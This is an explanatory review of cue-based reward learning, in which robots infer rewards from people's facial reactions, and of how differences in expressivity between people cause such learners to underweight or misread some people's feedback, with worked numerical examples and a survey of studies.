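# Differences in facial expressivity and their effect on robots that learn from human reactions

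## How a robot can learn from the faces of people watching it

A cue-based reward learner is a robot or software agent that infers how good its behavior was from people's spontaneous reactions to it, chiefly their facial movements. Its teacher is anyone whose reactions it uses as feedback, whether or not that person means to teach. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that people already scowl at robot vacuums and raise their eyebrows at cruise control, and that a machine able to interpret such reactions could learn from them without extra effort from the person. But people differ in expressivity, meaning how much, how often and how variously their faces move. Temperament, gender, culture, age and clinical conditions such as Parkinson's disease all affect it. A learner that depends on the face may therefore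 give some teachers too little influence or misjudge what they think of an event.

### Reward

Most of these learners build on reinforcement learning. An agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the agent maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

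A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game, but a household robot has no such score, because the right place for the cups depends on whose kitchen it is. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person evaluates the agent as it works. In TAMER, a method introduced by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in 2009, the person presses buttons for good and bad behavior. The agent builds a model of which actions earn approval, then picks the action with the best predicted feedback. The method works, but people tire of giving feedback. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) notes that in several TAMER studies people gave copious feedback early in training and very little later.

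### Deliberate feedback and spontaneous reactions

A button press is deliberate feedback to the robot with a meaning agreed beforehand, whereas a spontaneous reaction has no agreed meaning. Much of the literature calls the first kind explicit feedback and the second implicit feedback. Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, gives the example of someone making pizza with a robot that hands over the cheese before the pepperoni, although the person prefers to put the pepperoni on first. The mistake may seem too small for the person to press the "bad job" button, but they might still roll their eyes. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe implicit signals as ones that require interpretation, because people do not necessarily intend them to teach the robot.

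Facial reactions are hard for a robot to interpret. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Reactions follow an event after a variable delay, or precede it when the person sees it coming. Some facial movements last less than half a second. Outside the laboratory, the person may also be reacting to something other than the robot.

Acted expressions fall somewhere between deliberate feedback and spontaneous reactions. Someone who smiles broadly because an experimenter has asked for clear signals is giving feedback on purpose, much as they would by pressing a button. Several early experiments relied on such signals, so their results are weaker evidence of how well a robot would learn from someone who has forgotten the camera is there.

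### From video to action units

Before a robot can learn from a face, software has to turn the video into numbers. Most of this software uses terms from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978 for trained human coders. The system breaks facial expressions into action units, each one a visible movement. AU12 is the raising of the lip corners, AU4 is the lowering of the brows, and AU45 is a blink. Coders record which units are active and how strongly, but not what emotion they express. A smile with raised cheeks is coded as AU6 plus AU12 whether the person is pleased, polite or embarrassed. Computer-vision researchers have since produced large collections of faces labelled with action units or emotions, some posed and some from everyday settings. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of people's reactions to a failing medical robot, lists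 several of these collections.

OpenFace, a freely available toolkit, does the coding automatically. For each frame of video, it finds the face and estimates the position and rotation of the head, which action units are present, and how intense they are. The *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) used version 2.2.0, which detects the presence of 18 units and the intensity of 17. At 30 frames a second, one minute of video produces 1,800 rows of data.

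Those rows don't record whether the person liked what happened. To infer that, the learner needs a mapping, a rule that links facial movements to evaluations. The systems of the past two decades differ most in where their mappings came from.

### Early systems, with the meaning fixed in advance

The first designers wrote the rules for turning facial expressions into rewards by hand. Li and colleagues describe a robot that Joost Broekens trained this way in 2007. Each expression it recognized had a fixed numerical value, which the program added to the task's ordinary reward. The person wore nine stickers on their face to help the camera. A later tutoring robot by Gordon and colleagues spent two months in preschool classrooms with 34 children. Its software estimated each child's engagement and how positive their mood was, then added the two using weights the designers had chosen.

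Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, put a neural network in the place of the stickers. A camera filmed a person who was watching a small robot car explore a maze, the network classified the person's expression, and the program converted the result into +1 or −1. The method keeps two estimates of how good an action *a* is in a situation *s*. One, Q, comes from the reward that the task itself provides, such as a point for reaching the goal. The other, H, comes from the human feedback. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

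α_q Q(*s*, *a*) + α_h H(*s*, *a*)

and the weight α_h shrinks at every step, so that the person's influence fades as the agent gains experience of its own. Arakawa and colleagues also allowed for feedback that comes late, goes missing or stops altogether. A classification error was a more awkward matter, since it can turn approval into disapproval. They reported on their poster for *DQN-TAMER* that the car could make use of facial expressions even though recognition sometimes failed. The car was only a demonstration, however. The comparisons between algorithms used simulated observers.

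In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had an agent learn for itself what a user's facial expressions predicted. The agent had to choose a grip for each object it met, a task modeled on prosthetic hands. The user could press a button that gave a reward of −5 whenever the agent misbehaved, and every other step gave a reward of zero. The agent tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth and learned which arrangements of them tended to precede a button press. It eventually learned to keep switching grips until the user's expression signaled approval. When every round brought a new object, it needed 137 button presses on average, compared with 624 for an agent without access to the face. (Only the button had a preset value in the experiment, although Li and colleagues describe the values of the expressions as predefined.) The only user was a well-trained person whom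 the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible.

Li and colleagues asked 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, to train an agent to play the video game Infinite Mario. The visitors sat in front of a camera and pressed keys to give positive or negative feedback. Some were told that their facial expressions would also train the agent, but only the keypresses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in that setting. The researchers later used data from 498 people to train a network to predict from a person's face whether their feedback was positive or negative. The network did better on visitors who believed that their expressions counted, and who tended to exaggerate them. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone.

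### The EMPATHIC experiment

EMPATHIC came out the same year, from a group at the University of Texas at Austin and the engineering company Bosch that included both inventors of TAMER. To the group's knowledge, it was the first attempt to learn from people who had not been told to teach or react. The system is old now, but it is still a good one to study because the group documented each step, including the ones that worked poorly.

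To learn how faces correspond to evaluations, a network needs examples of faces paired with the correct evaluations, but nobody can directly observe how much a person likes an event. Cui and colleagues therefore tied events to known amounts of money. Seventeen observers watched a simulated taxi drive around an eight-by-eight grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car, and each point was worth a dollar to the observer. Each observer started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, won or lost chips according to its score, and exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card. The researchers told observers only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

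The researchers designed the taxi to drive badly. After each pickup or collision, the program chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and at every step it had a one in ten chance of choosing again. The observers therefore saw many good and bad events, and the researchers knew how much each event had cost or earned the observers.

Six of the paper's authors first tried the task themselves. They watched the observers' faces beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking scores −1, and guessing averages 0. The best judge averaged 0.57, the worst averaged −0.18,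 and the mean for all six was 0.21. Only the best judge did significantly better than chance after the researchers corrected for testing six people.

The researchers used this exercise to list seven telling gestures: smile, pout, raised eyebrows, frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll. Two of the researchers then marked every instance of these gestures in the videos without seeing the game.

The automatic version worked as follows.

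1. OpenFace extracted 35 action-unit readings from each frame, together with the position and rotation of the head.
2. The program subtracted a running average from the head readings, so that it did not matter where someone happened to sit, and computed how fast the head was moving to and fro, which helps to pick out nods and shakes.
3. It merged neighboring frames by keeping the highest value of each reading. The network received 13 merged frames for each event, starting at the event and running on after it, since many reactions come late.
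4. The network put out three probabilities, for −5, −1 and +6. In training it also had to predict the gestures that the two annotators had marked, an auxiliary task that was meant to help it get more out of a small dataset.

Cui and colleagues gave the network information only about the face and head, and none about the game, so that the same mapping could be used in other tasks.

The last stage turned separate guesses into a ranking. Three kinds of object allow six possible rankings, and the program began by giving all six the same probability. After each event it updated them by Bayes' rule,

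P(*m* | *q*, *x*) ∝ P(*q* | *x*, *m*) P(*m*)

where *m* is a ranking, *q* the event and *x* the observer's reaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi hits a parked car and the network assigns 0.5 to −5, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to +6. The program multiplies by 0.5 the probability of each ranking that puts parked cars last, by 0.3 where they come second and by 0.2 where they come first, and rescales the six results to add up to 1. Three nearly equal probabilities would have left the ranking almost where it was. At the end of the episode, the most probable ranking is the answer.

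### How well it worked, and for whom

Cui and colleagues set aside one of each observer's three episodes for the final test. On this holdout set, the inferred rankings beat chance, with p = 0.0024 for the network trained with the auxiliary task and p = 0.0207 for the one trained without it. These p-values make guessing an unlikely explanation, but they do not show for how many observers the rankings were correct. The test also used new recordings of the same seventeen people the network had trained on. The network had at least learned from the data how to interpret those people's faces, which mattered because smiles did not track reward, although several earlier systems had assumed they did.

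Scores varied from one observer to the next. When Cui and colleagues ran the network on the episodes that the human judges had seen, it generally did badly on the observers whom the judges had found difficult and well on those they had read well, with a few exceptions. The obvious explanation is that some faces showed little about how the taxi was doing, in which case a better network would not have helped much. Another possibility arises because the judges and the network were not independent of each other. The judges' experience shaped the list of gestures, and two of the authors supplied the labels for the auxiliary task, so both the judges and the network could have missed reactions that were not on the list.

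The researchers also tested the system live on ten people who had contributed no training data. The taxi updated its ranking during the drive and changed its behavior accordingly. It earned more than random moves would have in nine of the ten sessions. Seven sessions ended with the highest probability on rankings that lead to the best behavior, but only three ended with the program confident in rankings that put passengers first. The pandemic had made a laboratory study impossible, so the participants were friends of the researchers who took part at home, without pay or a practice drive. Cui and colleagues suspect that these conditions worsened the results, which is plausible because observers with no money at stake have less reason to react. Even so, results from ten friends are weak evidence that the mapping would work on strangers.

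A further test replaced the taxi with a real robot arm that sorted cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original observers watched it, and the network scored how positive their reactions were. The ranking of the arm's eight movement sequences based on these scores agreed fairly well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034), but only after averaging over the observers, which a robot at home usually can't do because it has no group watching it.

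These results come from a narrow sample. The seventeen observers, ten men and seven women, were mostly college students from the computer science department. They were aged 18 to 28, with a mean age of 20, and thirteen had studied AI or robotics but had not worked in it. The published breakdown also covers ownership of robotic gadgets, but not culture or clinical conditions.

Cui and colleagues warned that the system might behave unexpectedly with people whom the training data did not represent well, and that any one mapping might work better for some populations than for others. Builders have to test whether it does. Cui and colleagues also expected that training on a particular person would give a more effective mapping and might protect underserved groups from bias in the data. The study did not test this hypothesis, since all seventeen observers shared one network.

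### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Many of the newer robots that learn from people do not use the face. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) screened 199 publications from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 in which a robot learned a task from real people. Ratings on a screen were among the most common forms of feedback. Other studies used language, cameras and sensors that recorded behavior, or brain signals. The search terms, such as "user feedback" and "human preference", probably favored deliberate feedback, so the review shows common practice better than it shows the full range of what researchers have tried.

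Recent systems that use spontaneous signals draw them from several sources. The pizza-making robot of Candon, Zhang and colleagues learns from button presses together with the person's own actions, on the assumption that someone's choices in the shared task reveal their preferences. In simulations the combination improved the robot's estimate of those preferences, and tests with real users showed a similar trend. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) derives the reward from brain activity. A simulated robot arm trained on this reward performed about as well as one trained on a detailed reward written by hand. *EDITH* (2026) uses smart glasses to give a robot the wearer's gaze and field of view. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, a general-purpose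 model, interprets the body language of people a trash-collecting robot is approaching. These last two systems use gaze and body language to infer what a person wants from the robot, rather than how the person judges what it has just done.

Researchers still use facial expressions to detect robot errors. A program that recognizes from someone's reaction that the robot has made an error could supply a negative reward, although most of these studies stop at detection. Their results depend heavily on whether the program was trained on data from the same person. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025) trained a separate model for each of 26 people who had talked with a failing robot. Using the face alone, the best type of model distinguished frames before the first error from frames after it with 93.5% accuracy. That figure probably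 overstates how well the method works, because the researchers shuffled the frames before dividing them into training and test sets, so nearly identical neighboring frames could end up in both. Anything that changed during the session, such as the person's posture, would also have helped the model separate early frames from late ones.

In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) had people wear a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks. Each wearer first spent about five minutes copying facial movements from a video so the researchers could tune the system to that person. In usable data from 25 people, the system detected reactions to errors better than OpenFace readings or ordinary video did, and it worked especially well on new data from people already in its training data.

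Facial reactions are harder to interpret when they come from people who were not in a model's training data. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, gave competing teams webcam recordings of 45 people watching clips of robots and humans, most of which ended in failure. The task was to tell from a viewer's face whether the clip showed a failure, and nine of the 45 people appeared only in the test data. The organizers' model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.504, where guessing gives 0.5, largely because it labeled nearly every clip a failure. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organizers' model in at least one track. The ranking used scores pooled over all nine test participants, so a team could rank well with a model that failed on one or two of them.

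## How differences in expression change the weight of a person's feedback

A robot can fail to learn from someone's face because the person shows little reaction or because their reaction is misleading. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) describes people who watched a robot perform a dance and then told it whether it had got the dance right. Even when they noticed mistakes, three of them showed hardly any of the behaviors the researchers were looking for. Another person frowned, sighed, closed their eyes for a couple of seconds and frowned again, then told the robot it had been correct. A robot that relied on these reactions would have learned almost nothing from the first three people and would have learned the wrong thing from the fourth.

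A robot underweights a person's feedback when it gives their evaluations less influence than it would give the same evaluations from someone else. It misreads the feedback when it infers the wrong evaluation, such as disapproval from a face at rest. Both errors can happen when everyone is watching the same thing. In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023), which contains 2,452 reactions to 46 videos, people's responses to the same video differ in both type and size.

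### Baseline, gain, noise and mapping

A simple model separates the possible causes:

x = b + g·r + e

The software reduces a measured expression to a single number, x, with negative values standing for disapproval. The person's evaluation of the event is r, which is 0 for a neutral event and −2 for a failure. The baseline, b, is what the face shows when nothing good or bad is happening. The gain, g, is how far the face moves for each unit of r. The noise, e, is movement or measurement error unrelated to the event, such as chewing or a badly lit frame. Before any of this, the mapping determines which facial movements go into x and whether they count as good or bad.

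Real faces are less orderly than this model. In the EMPATHIC taxi experiment, Cui and colleagues found that single gestures did little to distinguish a loss of one dollar from a loss of five, so a face may show that something is bad without showing how bad. The model is still useful because an error in the baseline needs a different remedy from an error in the gain or the mapping.

### One rule for every face

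Suppose a learner assumes that everyone has a baseline of 0, a gain of 1 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. It flags a failure whenever x is below −1, halfway between the values it expects for a neutral event and a failure. The numbers in this and the following examples are invented for illustration.

| Teacher | Failures flagged | Neutral events flagged |
|---|---|---|
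| Typical (b = 0, g = 1) | 84% | 16% |
| Low gain (b = 0, g = 0.25) | 31% | 16% |
| Negative baseline (b = −1, g = 1) | 98% | 50% |
| Positive baseline (b = 1, g = 1) | 50% | 2% |

The low-gain teacher dislikes failures as much as the typical teacher does, but their face moves only to −0.5 on average, so the learner flags 31% of the failures. Even that figure overstates how well the learner detects the teacher's reactions, since noise alone would set off the flag 16% of the time.

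With the negative baseline (perhaps the corners of the person's mouth turn down at rest), the learner raises a false alarm on half of all neutral events. It also catches 98% of this person's failures, so this face would score best on a test that included only failures. With a positive baseline, such as a pleasant resting expression, the person has to dislike an event quite strongly before the learner detects it.

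If the robot only compares two actions in front of the same person, the baseline b is the same in both readings and cancels out. But the baseline matters when the robot adds up rewards over time. A baseline of −1 subtracts 20 points over twenty steps of helping someone and 5 points over five steps, so the robot may learn to stop helping early even though the person did not object to anything it did.

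### Adding up several people's reactions

Two people share a home with a robot vacuum cleaner. One of them mildly likes it running (r = +1) and the other dislikes it twice as much (r = −2). The sum is −1, so a robot that goes by the total should stop. But if the person who objects has a gain of 0.25, their face contributes only −0.5 on average, so the robot estimates a total of +0.5 and keeps vacuuming. Watching them for longer does not fix this, because it averages out the noise but not the error in the gain.

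The same difficulty arises wherever a system adds up values on different scales. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) discusses an agent that adds up the verdicts of several moral theories. If one theory's verdicts are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that several methods of making fair decisions for people with different rewards can give different answers after an affine transformation of the rewards. An affine transformation multiplies a number by one constant and adds another, which is what gain and baseline do to r.

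A robot cannot determine the right scale from a person's face alone, because only the product g·r of the person's gain g and evaluation r is visible. A person with a gain of 0.25 and an evaluation of −2 looks the same on average as a person with a gain of 1 and an evaluation of −0.5, even though the first person feels more strongly and shows less of it.

### What rescaling can repair

Once the learner has estimated a person's baseline and gain, it can remove their effect by calculating (x − b)/g. Subtracting the baseline returns both teachers with unusual resting faces to 84% of failures caught and 16% false alarms. How much dividing by the gain helps depends on where the noise comes from.

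If the noise consists of passing changes in feeling, the face shows it on the same reduced scale as everything else, so the low-gain teacher's noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25. Without correction, the learner catches only 2% of this person's reactions to failures, because their face rarely reaches −1. Dividing by 0.25 raises the figure to 84%, the same as for anyone else.

If the noise comes from the camera and the software, its standard deviation stays at 1 however little the face moves. Division then enlarges the noise along with the signal, raising that standard deviation to 4. The learner catches 60% of failures but also raises false alarms on 40% of neutral events. Averaging over n independent reactions divides the standard deviation by √n, so the learner needs 16 reactions from this person to match the reliability of one from the typical teacher. It may need more if the errors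 are not independent, for example because the light is bad all evening.

Most real noise probably comes from both the person and the equipment. If each contributes half of the typical teacher's noise variance, rescaling gives the low-gain teacher 63% hits and 37% false alarms. That is close to the result for equipment noise alone, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies the equipment's share of the variance by 16. A better camera could therefore improve this person's results more than a better estimate of their gain would.

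### Accuracy and influence

A Bayesian learner combines each reaction with what it expected beforehand. Suppose it knows b, g and the standard deviation σ of the noise, and expects evaluations to vary around 0 with a standard deviation of τ. Its best estimate of r is

r̂ = w·(x − b)/g, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/g²)

With τ = 2 and σ = 1, the weight w is 0.8 for the typical teacher and 0.2 for the low-gain teacher. An average reaction to a failure produces an estimate of −1.6 for the typical teacher but only −0.4 for the low-gain teacher.

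*Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), a study of college expansion in India, applies the same kind of formula to employers who judge graduates from imperfect signals. The noisier the signal about a graduate, the more the employer relies on beliefs about that person's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Similarly, if a robot formed its prior beliefs by watching expressive people, it will assume that a less expressive person shares their preferences wherever it hasn't learned otherwise.

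Still, giving less weight to the low-gain face makes a learner's estimates more accurate. Using (x − b)/g without the weight would give a mean squared error of 16 for each event, compared with 3.2 for the Bayesian estimate. Ignoring the face and always guessing 0 would give an error of 4, so using a single rescaled reaction without the weight is less accurate than ignoring it.

This accuracy does not immediately help the person who objects to the vacuuming. After one reaction from each person, the Bayesian estimates average +0.8 and −0.4, and the robot keeps vacuuming. After sixteen reactions from each, the estimates average about +1.0 and −1.6, and the robot stops. The robot that adds up uncorrected reactions would still be at +0.5.

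Equal accuracy and equal influence are therefore different goals. The learner can be equally accurate about both people only if it gets more reactions from the low-gain person or uses information other than facial expressions. Giving both people equal influence from the start means acting on estimates that are known to be poor, which a designer might reasonably accept when the decision is easy to reverse, as with the timing of the vacuuming.

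The gap widens when a robot responds only to strong evaluations. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) discusses a finding that Bayesian decision-makers who select fewer than half of a pool of candidates pick too few from the group whose quality they observe with more noise. Similarly, a robot that changes its behavior only when r̂ is below −1 will respond to 29% of the typical teacher's events and 13% of the low-gain teacher's, although both people dislike the same share of what it does.

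Giving unequal weight to people's feedback is not necessarily efficient, because the weights depend partly on how a robot is designed to learn about people. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, notes that some people read the economic theory as showing that such differences are unfortunate but efficient, and replies that several newer models treat the method of learning about people as a choice. A robot's designer makes a similar choice when deciding which camera to use, how long the robot watches before it acts, and whether it ever asks.

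### When the mapping is wrong

Suppose the learner counts a smile as approval, but one teacher smiles when frustrated. In the model, this person has a gain of −1. Failures move x to +2 on average, and the learner detects only about one in a thousand of them. Further reactions only increase its confidence that this person enjoys failures. Dividing by the size of the gain changes nothing, because the error is in the gain's sign.

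Reversing the sign would work for a teacher who always smiled at failures and frowned at successes, but not for one who smiled at both, since x would then be the same for good and bad events. In EMPATHIC, smiles did not track reward, but frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones. For reactions like these, the learner needs a mapping that gives less weight to smiles and more to other movements.

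*Human irrationality* (2021) studied a comparable mistake in learning from people's behavior. When a robot treated systematic irrationality as mere noise, its inferences could be worse than its initial beliefs. Knowing only the type of irrationality improved the results significantly. If that carries over to faces, knowing that someone smiles when things go wrong may be more useful than knowing their exact gain.

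### Which reactions enter the training data

Differences in gain also affect the data used to train a learner's mapping. If a researcher keeps only clips in which x is below −2, to get clear examples of disapproval, half of the typical teacher's reactions to failure qualify but only 7% of the low-gain teacher's do (with noise of 1 for both). A model trained on these clips will mostly reflect what disapproval looks like on expressive faces.

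The selection also hides the difference in gain that caused it. In the remaining clips, x averages −2.8 for the typical teacher's failures and −2.4 for the low-gain teacher's. Anyone who estimated gain from these clips would find the two teachers about equally expressive and see little need for a correction. If failures and neutral events were equally common before selection, a quarter of the low-gain teacher's remaining clips would show neutral events with unusually large noise, compared with 4% of the typical teacher's.

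Researchers sometimes exclude people entirely. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) left out two participants who showed no visible reaction to the robot's errors. Quality checks can have a similar effect. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how people label data for machine learning, argues that the usual measures of agreement reward researchers for removing annotators or labels that diverge from the rest. Annotators labeling facial reactions may well disagree most about faces that move little.

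### Reliability parameters in reward learning

Researchers who infer rewards from people's explicit choices have developed ways to model each teacher separately. A common formula gives the probability that a teacher prefers item *i* to item *j*:

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_i − r_j)))

The parameter β is the teacher's rationality. A teacher with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always chooses the better item. In the face model, the ratio g/σ has much the same effect. If two events differ by 2 units, the typical teacher's expressions give the correct ranking 92% of the time, and the low-gain teacher's give it 64% of the time. The word "rationality" is misleading here because the low-gain teacher knows exactly which event they prefer.

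*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate β for each teacher but assumes its value is known in advance. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate each teacher's β from their choices. The estimate is correct only up to an unknown scale, unless the difference in value between two items is already known. Someone who picks the better of two items 64% of the time may be careless, or may hardly mind which one they get. The same ambiguity arises with g·r, so the learner there also needs some events whose value to the person is already known.

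Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in simulations that overestimating β harmed learning much more than underestimating it. An overestimate makes the learner trust rankings too much. If it treats the low-gain teacher as typical, it takes each ranking of two events 2 units apart as evidence at odds of about 12 to 1. The correct odds are less than 2 to 1, because 36% of these rankings are wrong. Ghosal and colleagues advise builders who cannot estimate β accurately to err on the low side. This is sensible for a robot with one owner, but in a shared home, setting β too low for one person means that the others get their way more often.

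*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) uses a different parameter, the probability C that a trainer's "right" or "wrong" is correct. Each piece of feedback in favor of an action multiplies the odds that the action is best by C/(1 − C). That factor is 4 for a trainer with C = 0.8, 1 for a trainer who guesses, and ¼ for a trainer with C = 0.2. A trainer who is usually wrong is therefore as useful as one who is usually right, provided the learner knows it. In a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, the program's estimates of C converged on the true values. The program performed much worse when the researchers fixed C at 0.8 for a trainer whose true value was different. This suggests that a robot could learn from a person who smiles at failures, so long as they do it consistently.

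To estimate C, the program compared the trainers' feedback with its own experience of the game's rewards. A household robot often has no such reward, and the obvious substitute is to compare different people's feedback. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to people who compared pairs of answers from language models. It estimated how often each annotator would report preferring the first answer, preferring the second, or a tie, given each possible true preference. These estimates can distinguish someone who often reports a tie from someone who often reports the opposite of the true preference, a difference similar to that between underweighting and misreading. But the method then reduces each annotator's estimates to one reliability score, the average probability of a correct report, so these two people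 can get the same score.

Training on the reweighted data improved the language models in most comparisons. Two details would be a concern if the method were applied to faces. In one of the two datasets, which had 227 annotators, the lowest scores went mainly to people who had labeled very few examples, so a low score often reflected too little data rather than poor judgment. The method also drops comparisons it classifies as ties, which made up 29% of that dataset, compared with 12% under simple voting. A learner that treated an unmoving face as a tie would discard much of what it recorded from low-gain teachers.

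Agreement is an even worse measure of reliability when people want different things. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that sincerely disagreed with the majority on some items. Standard methods that assume a single correct answer stayed accurate about the majority's views but became less accurate about the minority's as the number of disputed items grew. NUTMEG estimates a separate answer for each group, and it recovered most of the minority's views. But it needs to be given each person's group, and it assumes that everyone in a group agrees. In a household where four people like the evening vacuuming and one does not, a robot that measured reliability by agreement could treat the fifth person's expressions as unreliable.

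Freedman and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all teachers share the same preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues that the main difficulty is deciding what the learner should estimate: an average over everyone, a value for each subgroup, a value for each person, or some compromise that holds up across them. A robot that brings one person their tea needs to learn that person's preferences, while a robot that sets the temperature of a shared room needs a rule for combining the preferences of everyone in it.

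Some learners also use reliability to decide whom to consult. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of β could lead a system to consult certain groups too rarely, and they recommend checking the estimates for demographic bias. A robot that watched whichever face was easiest to read would collect the fewest reactions from the low-gain teacher, even though it needs sixteen times as many from that teacher.

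## Differences between individuals, and between women and men

Real people's faces respond very differently to the same event, as the invented low-gain teacher's did in the earlier examples. *From seeing to showing*, a review of how people produce emotional expressions, describes a classic experiment in which Carney Landis exposed people to music, odors and electric shocks. He found that their spontaneous expressions varied substantially from one person to the next. For a robot, it matters just as much whether these differences last. If someone has a lively face on Monday and a still one on Tuesday, the robot gains little by learning how expressive they were on Monday.

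### How stable expressivity is

In *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024) measured expressivity in two sets of video calls. In the first set, 52 people each talked with the same woman, a researcher posing as another participant. Each pair spent two minutes getting to know each other. Then they had to divide a bonus payment, and the researcher opened by asking for 80% of it. Afterwards they chatted for two more minutes, and the participant now believed that a good impression would earn them more money. Software tracked 16 action units, and the researchers combined six measures into one expressivity score. The measures included how many movements a face made per minute, how long the movements lasted and how many different ones appeared.

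People who were expressive in one setting were generally expressive in the others. Scores correlated at 0.82 between the neutral and the friendly conversation, 0.61 between the neutral conversation and the argument over money, and 0.59 between the friendly conversation and the argument. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the score in one setting predicted the score in the other exactly, and 0 that it was no help.)

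The second set consisted of unscripted conversations among 1,315 people in the United States. Here the six measures fell into two groups, so Kavanagh and colleagues gave each person two scores, one mainly for how much the face moved and one for how varied the movements were. In the 640 people who had more than one conversation, the score from one call correlated with the same person's average in their other calls at 0.74 for amount and 0.59 for variety. In another 115 comparisons, between calls at least four months apart, the correlations were 0.55 for amount and 0.36 for variety. The person's identity accounted for 58% of the variance in amount and 32% of the variance in variety, while their conversation partner's identity accounted for less than 1% of either.

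Expressivity is therefore a fairly stable trait. A robot that measured a person's expressivity in spring would still have a rough but useful estimate in autumn, and could use it to correct its readings of that person. But all these people were talking to another person. Someone watching a robot load a dishwasher may say nothing and have nobody to smile at, so the correlations may not be the same.

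The robot would still have to measure each person's expressivity, even if it had their answers to a personality questionnaire. In the larger sample, extraverted people had more expressive faces. Extraversion was the best predictor among the five traits the researchers tested, but it explained at most about 1% of the variance.

### Expressive faces are not always easier to read

Kavanagh and colleagues found that more expressive people were no easier to read, although raters believed they were. They measured readability, meaning how accurately others can tell from a person's face what that person reports thinking or feeling. The researchers showed 176 raters silent clips from the first set of calls and asked questions such as whether the person disapproved of the offer to split the money, or found a joke funny. They then compared the answers with what the people in the clips had reported about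 themselves.

The face model from the previous section suggests one reason. An expressivity score measures all facial movement, so it rises with a person's noise as well as their gain. Two people might both have a gain of 1 and evaluations with a standard deviation of 1, but the first has noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the second has noise with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because they raise their eyebrows whenever they talk. The second person's face moves more, but its movement correlates with their evaluations at only 0.45, compared with 0.71 for the first.

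The scoring method may also have put expressive people at a disadvantage. Kavanagh and colleagues measured the distance between the raters' average answer and the person's own answer on a common scale. A face that gives no strong impression gets a middling rating, which is never very far off. If the ratings contained no information, a rating in the middle would differ from the person's own answer by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and a rating 1.5 standard deviations above the middle would differ by 1.6. If expressive faces attract more extreme ratings, as seems likely, the raters had to read them more accurately to get the same score.

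Other researchers have measured readability in a way that avoids this problem, and several found that expressivity does help. In *It Takes Two*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) filmed people talking about the best and worst events of their lives. The speakers then watched their own videos and moved a slider to show how good or bad they had felt at each moment. Thirty-three viewers used the same slider to judge the speakers' feelings. The correlation between the two sets of ratings measures what psychologists call empathic accuracy. A viewer can rate someone as too cheerful throughout (an error in baseline) or underestimate every swing in their mood (an error in gain) and still score well, as long as the ups and downs come at the right times.

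Viewers' accuracy, measured as a correlation, averaged 0.47. It was higher for speakers who described themselves as expressive on a questionnaire (r = 0.21), although these speakers did not report stronger feelings than the others. Even for the least expressive quarter of speakers, accuracy averaged 0.34. Later studies also found that expressive people are easier to judge. *The Influence of Affective Empathy and Autism Spectrum Traits on Empathic Accuracy* used the same questionnaire and found a clear effect, and *Empathic accuracy in individuals at ultra-high risk for psychosis* found an effect both in viewers at high risk of psychosis and in the comparison group.

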